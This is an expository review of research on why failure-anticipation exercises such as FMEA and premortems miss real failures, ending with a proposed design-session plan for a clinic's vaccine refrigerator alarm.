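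People also tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated that tornadoes killed 564 Americans a year, when they killed about 99, and that diabetes killed 1,476, when it killed 38,950. The researchers checked two newspapers, which had reported 36 and 25 tornado deaths over the sampled months and no more than one death from diabetes. Drama is not the only reason for these errors, because people generally overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Slovic and colleagues also acknowledge that the newspapers may have been following their readers' interests.

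These studies don't directly explain the gaps in the hospital lists, because they all concern how likely people think an event is once somebody has mentioned it, and the hospital teams' problem was that nobody did. An omitted dose does resemble diabetes here, as it is common, usually harmless and hard to make a story of. Teams don't always inflate dramatic failures, either. The English cancer centre rated treating the wrong patient as unlikely. In the fault-tree experiments, adding detail to the branches changed people's estimates only slightly. Vividness probably distorts scenarios more than it does terse FMEA tables.

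### What everyone already knows

A group can know more than any of its members only if they tell each other what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two candidates each had four good points and four bad ones.

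In 18 groups, every student read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, and each member of a group read a different two. Together, each group still had all the information, and the researchers had warned everyone that their files might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A. All seven that did included at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

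Discussion made matters worse in one version of the experiment, where everyone's files favoured the same rival. Support for that rival rose from 61% of the students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. When Stasser and Titus tested their memory, the students recalled more of the winner's good points than they had before the discussion, but most of those points had been in everyone's files from the start.

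Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person at a meeting has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If only one person knows a fact, it has a 30% chance of coming up. If all four know it, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Groups can favour familiar facts even when nobody is shy or stubborn. Stasser and Titus think that people also favour facts that support the choice they have already made, which biases the discussion further.

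The finding has held up outside the original setting. In Larson, Christensen and colleagues' *Diagnosing groups* (1998), teams of three doctors diagnosing invented cases were more likely to mention facts they all had than facts only some of them had, and mentioned them earlier. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the unshared information it discussed. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still picked the worse option even when they were paid for choosing well. More talk may not help either. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and, according to the British Psychological Society, found that groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew.

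Researchers who pooled 45 comparisons found the bias smaller than they had expected, and weaker in groups that had few options to choose from or less than half an hour to talk. A session for listing possible failures usually has neither limit, since the list is open-ended and the meeting often lasts for hours, so the bias could be stronger there. That is a guess, because the groups in these experiments were choosing between options, not listing hazards.

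Embarrassment seems to play a part too. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports more of the premortem-style experiments with candidates for university president, with transcripts of the students' discussions. Fourteen of 17 groups opened by asking everyone for their choice. When a member mentioned a fact that wasn't in the others' files, some of the others nodded along. The title quotes what one student admitted when her group worked out that their files were different.

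As in Nicholson's thesis, groups abandoned right choices as well as wrong ones. In a study of 56 groups, with no control group, 31 chose the best candidate before imagining failure and 24 chose her afterwards. In a second study, 10 of 33 premortem groups that had started out wrong corrected themselves, and none of 26 control groups did. This analysis excluded groups that had started out right, so it could not show whether the premortem led any of them to abandon a right choice. Students who did the premortem were not significantly more likely to realise that they held different information. The exercise may have helped by loosening their attachment to their first choice.

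If groups mainly discuss what they all know, they should miss failures that only one person has spotted. This explanation fits the slow algorithm in Klein's example and the launch constraint that Marshall kept to itself, but it fits the antibiotic teams badly. Every nurse knows that doses get missed, so the teams should have listed omitted doses first. Perhaps missed doses were so familiar that the teams no longer counted them as failures, but no experiment on hidden information tests that.

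### Work on paper and work on the ward

Safety researchers, notably the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, distinguish "work as imagined" from "work as done". Designers and managers work from procedures and diagrams, but the people who carry out the work adapt it to interruptions, missing equipment and colleagues on leave, so failures arise in steps no document contains.

A clinic's written procedure might tell the nurse on call to keep the alarm phone with her at all times. In practice, nurses swap shifts in the corridor and leave the phone at reception, where it's easy to find. A team that analyses the procedure will ask whether the phone could break or run out of charge, but not whether it's in the same building as the nurse.

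Some large failures follow this pattern. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators with poor training and a poor control room repeatedly misread the reactor's condition and took the wrong action. Slovic and colleagues cite this as an example of how experts overlook routes to disaster. They also cite dams and levees, which make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose, which an engineer studying only the levee would not have foreseen.

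There is little direct evidence that this gap explains what failure lists miss. The best evidence is circumstantial and comes from the diagram that led the warfarin groups to overlook other services and the HAZOP that Danish engineers did before anyone had written the operating procedures. The hospital results count against the gap as a general explanation, because those teams knew the work first-hand and still missed much of what their colleagues reported. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would give one team the written procedure and another team a week on the ward, then check both teams' lists against the same log.

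### Parts and combinations

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that methods such as FMEA wrongly assume that accidents start with a broken part whose effects spread. In complex systems, she says, accidents often happen when every part meets its specification but the combination is dangerous.

She often uses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, as an example. The most probable cause is that the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such a signal, and the software met its written requirements. An engineer who asked how the sensor could fail and how the program could fail could have answered both questions correctly without preventing the loss.

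Slovic and colleagues' list includes two more examples. The DC-10 airliner's designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for the safety systems ran close together, and in 1975 one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If each of the five had a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action and they failed independently, the chance of losing all five at once would be 1 in 10 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all five is a million times higher, and such a fire isn't a fault in any of the five systems.

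Teams that review a design part by part skip combinations of parts partly because there are so many. A design with 50 parts has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. At five minutes each, reviewing the parts would take a little over four hours and reviewing the pairs about 102 hours. There are 19,600 sets of three.

Leveson's argument explains the famous accidents better than it explains the hospital logs. A part-by-part method can find omissions, since "not done" is the most obvious way for the step "give the dose" to fail, and the antibiotic teams had that step in front of them. Delays fit the argument better, because every step can go right while the whole sequence takes too long. The strongest support comes from the Danish distillation plant, where engineers found far more hazards once they also asked what would happen if an operator acted late or not at all. But that result shows the value of asking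 the right questions, and it is little evidence about whether breaking a system into parts is itself the mistake. The logs may also contain few combinations of errors because a nurse who files a report describes one error and can't see the others behind it.

### No feedback on imagined failures

People usually get better at a judgment when they find out quickly whether they were right. A team that lists possible failures rarely finds out, because the project ends, the members move on, and nobody goes back to the list.

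Slovic and colleagues describe how overconfident people are when they don't get that correction. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would have missed only once in 128 times, though they may have shared one wrong assumption about the clay. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams.

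These results show that experts are overconfident, but not that feedback would correct it. Instruction alone didn't correct it in one experiment, where people who had heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration still got only 83% of answers right when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or better. Those odds imply at least 98%. The car mechanics are better evidence about feedback, because they find out every day why cars don't start. They noticed more of the missing branches than the students did, but far from all of them.

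Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. A driver who tailgates for years without a crash may conclude that it's safe. In a study that Slovic and colleagues quote, people who lived on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. A hospital team that learned only from its log might likewise list last year's incidents and little else.

Even a conscientious team would need about 25 failures to estimate what share of them its list had anticipated, to within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence. The clinic had five failures in two years, so at that rate its staff would have to keep the list and the records for a decade. Each time they fixed something on the list, they would also lose the chance to find out whether it would ever have happened.

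### Why good lists look bad afterwards

Fixing foreseen failures also skews the record of what went wrong. If the clinic had fixed the two failures it foresaw, its record would have contained only unforeseen ones. The size of the skew depends on how many failures a team lists and how well its fixes work.

Suppose a system would have 100 equally likely failures without any exercise. The team lists a share *r* of them, and its fixes reduce the risk of each listed failure by a share *e*.

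1. The team misses 100(1 − *r*) failures. Nobody fixes these, so all of them happen.
2. It lists 100*r*. After the fixes, 100*r*(1 − *e*) of these still happen.
3. Dividing the missed failures by all those that happen gives

unforeseen share = (1 − *r*) / ((1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *e*))

If a design would have 100 failures without any intervention, a team might list 70 of them in advance and make fixes that prevent 80% of those. The 14 listed failures that still occur and the 30 that the team missed add up to 44, a fall of 56%. But 30 of the 44, or 68%, are surprises, so anyone who looked only at the failures that occurred would conclude that the team had foreseen less than a third of its problems.

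| Share listed (*r*) | Effect of fixes (*e*) | Failures that happen | Unforeseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 100 | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 65 | 46% |
| 70% | 80% | 44 | 68% |
| 70% | 100% | 30 | 100% |
| 32% | none | 100 | 68% |

Two rows have the same unforeseen share, 68%, but in one the exercise prevented more than half of the failures, and in the other a team with a poor list changed nothing. Being surprised by failures therefore can't show whether an exercise worked. That requires counting failures with and without the exercise, as the researchers did with the cadets' fouls.

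The assumptions are rough. If the obvious failures are also the frequent ones, *r* should be the share of expected failures that the list contains, not the share of kinds of failure. Fixes can also create new failures, such as a backup siren that staff unplug because it keeps going off. If the fixes in the example added 10 failures, the total would be 54 and the unforeseen share 74%. *e* is often close to zero because teams list failures without changing the plan, as the game developers mostly did.

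Run backwards, the formula shows how far a record might understate a list. If *c* is the coverage that researchers measure,

*r* = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*))

The Erlangen list covered 68% of later reports. If the department's fixes had halved the risk of everything on it, the list would originally have contained about 81% of the failures that were coming. This correction does not apply to the antibiotic teams, because every incident in their log happened before they made their two lists. The lists cannot have prevented any of those incidents, so the teams simply failed to anticipate omitted doses. Earlier safeguards could also have lowered a list's coverage at any of the hospitals, since a service that has run for years has already guarded against the failures that were easiest to foresee.

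### Are the listed failures imaginary?

Some critics go further and say that these discussions dwell on imaginary failures. The best-documented case is a public debate, larger than any design meeting, about recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another). In the 1970s, researchers in the field warned of a remote risk that newly made organisms might escape. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, scarier scenarios got more publicity, and many people "completely lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical". Leaders of the field soon regretted raising the subject. The account dates from 1978, when the debate was still going on, so it is evidence that discussion can exaggerate a risk, but it doesn't show that this risk was imaginary.

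Some supporting evidence comes from closer to design. Most of the failures on the Seattle list, and about half of those on the Erlangen list, were not observed. People who imagine their own failure also tend to blame causes outside their control. Tversky and Kahneman's study of forecasters shows that a plausible cause can make an unlikely event seem more likely. A team that spends its budget on preventing the failure with the most gripping story may well spend it badly.

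The charge that these discussions produce imaginary failures is overstated. A short or incomplete log can't show that a listed failure is imaginary just because it hasn't been observed, and a failure prevented by a fix is as absent from the log as one that was never possible. The Danish engineers, at least, still considered most of their listed hazards significant once the plant was built. The experiments on groups also count against the charge, since people left to themselves talk about what they all already know rather than inventing things.

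The evidence for these explanations also varies in strength. The experiments on missing branches and on unshared information are solid, but their participants were judging cars and candidates, and only the failure to notice missing branches fits the hospital misses well. The effect of vivid detail is equally well established and probably matters most when a group writes scenarios. Strong cases and one good comparison support Leveson's argument. The explanations based on the gap between documents and practice and on the lack of feedback are reasonable conjectures, but no one has tested them on failure lists.

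## Changes that help these exercises find more

If people at a meeting talk mostly about what they all know, the leader can ask them to write down possible failures before anyone speaks. Researchers have tested this change more thoroughly than any other, but nearly always in studies of generating ideas rather than identifying failures.

### Writing before talking

Psychologists usually compare a group that brainstorms aloud with the same number of people working alone, whose lists they merge, counting duplicates once. When researchers pooled the early experiments in 1991, the talking groups did significantly worse on the number and quality of ideas. The gap was wider in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

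The researchers blamed social pressures, but critics replied that the method couldn't rule out a simpler cause. According to *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this work, the main cause is that people have to take turns speaking. Five people in a ten-minute discussion share ten minutes of speaking time, but they would have fifty minutes between them if they all wrote at once. Klein's premortem mostly avoids this problem because members write down their reasons before taking turns to share them.

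People seem to do best when they alternate between working alone and working in a group. Utley, in *Alternate Solo & Team*, quotes Korde and Paulus, who found in three experiments that this produced the most ideas. Paulus also tested employees at work, who wrote for eight minutes at a time and then read one another's ideas for three. They produced 71% more ideas per person per minute than they did as a talking group, according to *Brainwriting*, a blog post by the company Graphite that recommends the technique.

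More ideas needn't mean more real failures found. The nearest evidence on this is Bengtsson and Bosch's experiment with software change scenarios, in which groups did better than individuals only if their members had prepared beforehand. In another experiment, the advantage of working alone shrank when groups had plenty of data to consider, so a team with many incident records might gain less from it. Members are unlikely to notice the ideas lost in group brainstorming, since people in these experiments tend to rate it as the more effective method.

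### Checklists and the question "how?"

A risk checklist lists things that have gone wrong on other projects. Keil, Li and colleagues (2008) studied how such lists affect people who run software projects in *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception*. Li (2013) reports in *The Impact of Risk Checklists on Project Manager's Risk Perception and Decision-Making* that a checklist helped managers identify more risks, but the number they identified did not significantly correlate with what they decided. Li suspects that some risks carry more weight than others. If so, a checklist could still be worth using for the one item that stops a bad project, and a count of risks wouldn't show that benefit.

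Checklists can also create blind spots. *Attention-shaping tools, expertise, and perceived control in IT project risk assessment* (2007) describes a role-playing experiment with 118 IT project experts and 140 novices, in which checklists helped novices see the listed risks but made other risks easier to miss. The students who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree had a similar problem. The experts perceived more risk than the novices, but expertise generally had no effect on whether people continued the project, while how much control they felt they had did.

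One way to get around the blind spots is to use a checklist late in the exercise. *Risk Checklists*, from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), makes it the final step of risk identification, and the British defence guidance on SWIFT tells leaders to consult it only when ideas run out. NASA's *Risk Management Checklists* offers lists for each phase of a software project as "starter material", which suggests using them first. Both orders seem to be supported only by reasoning, not by empirical evidence.

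Having people write about how a project is being carried out before they list its risks takes little effort and may help them list more. Keil and Lee (2019), in *Judgment and Decision Making in Managing IT Project Risks*, had 68 IT project managers read about a project. Some then wrote about how the team was implementing the system, and the others wrote about why. Afterwards, the "how" group listed an average of 2.50 risks each, and the "why" group listed 1.72. Because every manager did one of the two writing tasks, the experiment can't show whether writing about "how" helped or writing about "why" got in the way. Nobody checked whether the extra risks were realistic, either.

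Asking "how" may also make people less inclined to act. In another of the experiments, 70 managers considered a risk their team had already identified, a quarrel over development methods. Those who wrote about how they would respond were less willing to respond than those who wrote about why they would (average ratings of 5.49 and 6.10). A team might therefore ask "how does this work?" when listing failures and "why is this worth fixing?" when deciding what to do.

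Keil and Lee also found that beliefs about a risk's likelihood can distort ratings of its impact, a problem that affects FMEA scoring. Managers who were told that five risks were almost certain to occur rated their impact at 64 out of 100, while managers who were told the same risks were almost certain not to occur rated it at 49, although likelihood doesn't change how much harm a risk would do if it occurred. A team that settles likelihood first may therefore underrate the harm from rare failures. Keil and Lee recommend judging likelihood and impact separately.

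### Stories of past failures

Designers may remember a rule better if they know about the accident behind it. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (Anandayuvaraj, Thulluri and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 21 computer engineering students, who made eight design choices for a warehouse run by connected robots. Each choice was between a cheaper and a costlier option, such as one or two obstacle sensors, and the students had a budget because people in trial runs without one always picked the safest option. Seven students had no help, eight read two design guidelines, and six read the guidelines along with stories of the failures that inspired them.

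The three groups chose about equally well, but their reasons differed. Students who had read guidelines or stories mentioned how critical a part was almost twice as often as those with no help. The story readers mentioned safety most, and the students with guidelines alone mentioned it least. The story readers also misjudged how critical a part was more often than the guideline readers, perhaps because reading about disasters had made them overcautious.

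With six to eight people in a group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in choices, so finding none is weak evidence that there was no effect. The differences in the reasons students gave are not much stronger evidence of an effect, since students may have been repeating words they had just read.

Designers can also take too narrow a lesson from a story. One of the two stories was based on the 737 MAX crashes, and its lesson was to add a second sensor. The aircraft already had two, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, and the false reading also set off misleading alarms. A designer who remembers only that lesson will not think to ask what else a false reading sets off.

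### Why teams seldom have usable records

Few teams have a good collection of such failures. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre, expecting to find a model of good practice. All ten had seen types of failure recur, and none described a formal process for learning from failures.

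Half of them said that nobody wrote lessons down. The notes that did exist were scattered across an issue tracker, a wiki, meeting minutes and chat channels, and people often couldn't find them, so they asked the department's most experienced engineer instead. That engineer recalled a distraught project manager phoning to say that a satellite wouldn't start. The engineer recognised the fault as one that someone had fixed three months earlier.

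All ten engineers blamed lack of time, and six also mentioned turnover. One asked how anybody could train a team that changes every six months. Project money tends to run out before anyone reviews the project. The centre's guidelines on documenting problems didn't help much because nobody enforced them. The senior engineer described a questionnaire for applying old lessons to new designs, but no other interviewee mentioned it, and the engineer conceded that people don't use it.

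All ten worked in one department and two were co-authors of the study, but five people at other organisations, in fields such as defence, healthcare and car making, described similar habits. A design team that wants to learn from past failures may therefore have to collect them itself, and could start by talking for an hour with whoever has been there longest.

### Starting from the log

Roberts, Remy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, show how a team can use even a short failure log. They work at a medical school in Barbados where students practise on manikins and actors while cameras record them for grading. The staff logged 22 equipment failures in two years, which the researchers sorted into nine failure modes and scored as in an FMEA.

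A manikin shutting down got the highest severity score and happened four times, more often than any other failure. But everyone in the room notices it at once, so its risk priority number was 10 × 7 × 2 = 140. A camera that failed to record an exam scored 9 × 6 × 7 = 378, because the exam seemed normal and staff found out only when somebody asked for the video.

Nobody outside the research team checked the detectability scores, but they hardly affect this result. With the shutdown scored 2, the failed recording would still rank higher with any detectability score of 3 or more (9 × 6 × 3 = 162). Other rankings are less certain. General sound and video faults ranked third with a severity of 9, but on the team's scale, faults that neither stopped the session nor lost an exam recording seem to merit a 6. That score would move them to sixth.

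Roberts and colleagues recommend logging every fault, even one that takes two minutes to fix, and noting when it happened and when somebody noticed it. Staff describe the fault in their own words, and at least two people later sort the descriptions into failure modes. The first remedy for a silent failure should be a check that exposes it. At the school, staff will have to confirm that a recording exists before they release the room. The researchers have not yet reported whether this works.

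Logs undercount silent failures, so they work better when added to the failures a team imagines, as the Erlangen department did with its reports.

### Training against bias

Managers could also try training the people in the meeting. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a course of about 40 minutes against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already think. The course consisted of a lecture and a group exercise modelled on the decision to launch Challenger. The study involved 118 master's students and 71 analysts, more than half of those who assess national risks in one European country.

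Both groups showed less confirmation bias on a questionnaire afterwards, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. But every group's average stayed above 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means bias on every question. Participants also tended to think they were less biased than other people, and that belief was unrelated to how biased they were, so a leader would learn little by asking team members about their own bias.

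No comparison group answered both questionnaires without the training, so practice might explain some of the gain. The researchers tested people straight after the course and never asked them to list risks. The analysts had just finished their national risk assessment, so the training came too late to affect it. It is still unknown whether the training would make a failure list longer or better.

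A checklist for aerospace teams has even weaker evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons, 2018) describes steps such as consulting data from past projects and bringing in several perspectives. The advice is sensible, but its support is a survey of experts' opinions of the checklist.

### Trying instead of imagining

A list can contain only failures that somebody thought of. A trial can expose one that nobody did.

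Hospital staff often test a procedure by acting it out in a simulation. In *Augmenting health care failure modes and effects analysis with simulation* (2014), two teams brainstormed the weak points of a process, then simulated it, and both found additional weak points. Roberts and colleagues cite this as evidence that simulation reveals more failures than brainstorming, but a second look of any kind would probably have found some too. A fair test would have another team do a second brainstorm of the same length instead of the simulation.

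*Documentation framework for healthcare simulation quality improvement activities* describes a project in which staff acted out care in the real building and noticed that people could trip over the power cords of the cancer treatment chairs. They also found that nurses had no standing orders for giving adrenaline in an emergency, although the site had no resuscitation team. The hospital moved the equipment and approved the orders.

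Watching real work may help with organisational failures, which Suokas and Pyy found hardest to identify at a desk. Five studies covered in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of work on surgery, combined a version of FMEA with direct observation and found problems including poor communication, understaffing and barriers between ranks. Because the teams used both methods, it's hard to tell how much either one contributed.

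Final checks and start-up at the Danish distillation plant revealed about 20 problems that all the desk work had missed, one of the few cases where such problems were counted. Sometimes a single trial is enough to reveal a problem, as when a water test showed the shuttle's booster joint opening.

Programmers can do something similar by triggering each error their program already recognises, the kind of simple test that Yuan and colleagues recommended for data systems. Fault injection extends this to a whole working system, where engineers deliberately unplug a cable, stop a server or feed in a false reading. They need to inject the fault at its source, which Boeing didn't do in its simulator tests of MCAS.

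Nobody seems to have given matched teams the same design, had one team list failures while the other built a prototype or injected faults, and counted what each found. Both approaches clearly have gaps. If a fault affects one alarm in 20, the chance that twelve monthly tests will show it at least once is only

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A team can try out a design only once it has a working version or a model. The team in *Proactive patient safety* simulated care in a new hospital before it opened, which let them fix problems and test the fixes. But the building was already finished, so they could do little to change major design decisions. A computer model can be used earlier. In *Reducing failures in daily medical practice*, researchers added one to a team's FMEA of how surgical patients get their drugs, and it uncovered links between failure modes. They also used it to forecast that the right measures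 would get 99% of the required drugs to patients on time, but this had not yet been confirmed in practice.

Imagining failures is still useful for choosing what to test. In *Quality Improvement Methodology to Optimize Safe Early Mobility*, staff at a children's intensive care unit used their FMEA and earlier research to write four scenarios, including a fall and a dislodged breathing tube, and acted them out on the ward.

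### A session for a small design team

Suppose the clinic hires a developer and a technician to build its refrigerator alarm. They hold the session when they have only a rough prototype and can still change everything easily. The on-call nurse and the receptionist join them, because many of the failures that hospital teams missed were delays, omissions or problems between departments. A manager from another clinic leads the session, since someone who didn't work on the design has less reason to defend it. This choice of participants is based on reasoning, because nobody has compared different groups.

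The technician brings the prototype and a one-page drawing that covers the process from the delivery of the vaccine to the nurse shutting the refrigerator door. The warfarin groups missed risks that fell outside their narrower diagram. The leader brings a checklist and a list of past incidents from both clinics, and keeps them face down at first.

| Minutes | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
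| 0–10 | Each person writes how a warm refrigerator leads to a nurse arriving | Keil and Lee's managers listed more risks after writing about "how" |
| 10–18 | The leader announces that the alarm has failed, and everyone writes reasons alone | Experiments on certainty and on brainstorming |
| 18–26 | They read each other's sheets for three minutes, then write for five more | Experiments on alternating solo and group work |
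| 26–50 | They read out reasons in turn, then ask of each step: "Not at all? Too late? Wrong person?" | Similar questions exposed many extra hazards at the Danish plant |
| 50–60 | They turn over the checklist and incidents and add what is missing | Argument, from the blind spots that checklists gave novices |
| 60–75 | They rate the harm from each failure, then its likelihood on a fresh sheet, then say who would notice and when | Keil and Lee on impact; Roberts and colleagues on silent failures |
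| 75–90 | They ask why each serious failure is worth preventing, then choose a change, a test or acceptance | Keil and Lee on willingness to act; game teams that listed fixes and rarely made them |

The meeting takes 7.5 hours of staff time, compared with an average of 96 for published healthcare FMEAs. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and most of the experiments it is based on counted ideas or risks without checking whether they came true.

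The team has to make each entry specific enough to test. "The message doesn't get through" becomes "at night, the text doesn't reach the nurse on call, and nobody knows until morning". The technician can test that by putting the sensor in a cup of warm water at 2 a.m. on a night the nurses don't expect. The prototype passes if the nurse on call phones back within 15 minutes.

That one test would expose a departed nurse's number, a spam filter or a silenced phone, even if nobody had listed them. If the technician repeats it after every software update, it will also catch a temperature limit that the update has reset. It can't prevent a delivery from sitting at reception, so the receptionist's entry leads to a rule that the courier must hand the box to a named person.

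When a team decides to accept a possible failure, such as the mobile network going down for an hour, it can write down the reason and who agreed to it. The acceptance then ends the first time something contradicts that reason. Before the Challenger accident, NASA kept accepting scorched O-rings partly because each safe landing seemed to justify the last decision. One accident is weak evidence for the rule, but the rule takes almost no effort to follow.

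Each entry on the list needs a named owner and a date. The leader keeps an unaltered copy, and someone outside the design team records when every failure and near miss happened and when somebody noticed it. The team compares this log with the list after one month, after six months, and then twice a year. They mark each event as listed, partly listed or missing, and note which entries they had already fixed, because preventing a listed failure makes the list look less accurate.

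The clinic had five failures in two years, too few to estimate what share of failures its list contained. Ten clinics with the same alarm and the same failure rate would together log about 25 in a year, enough for a rough estimate.
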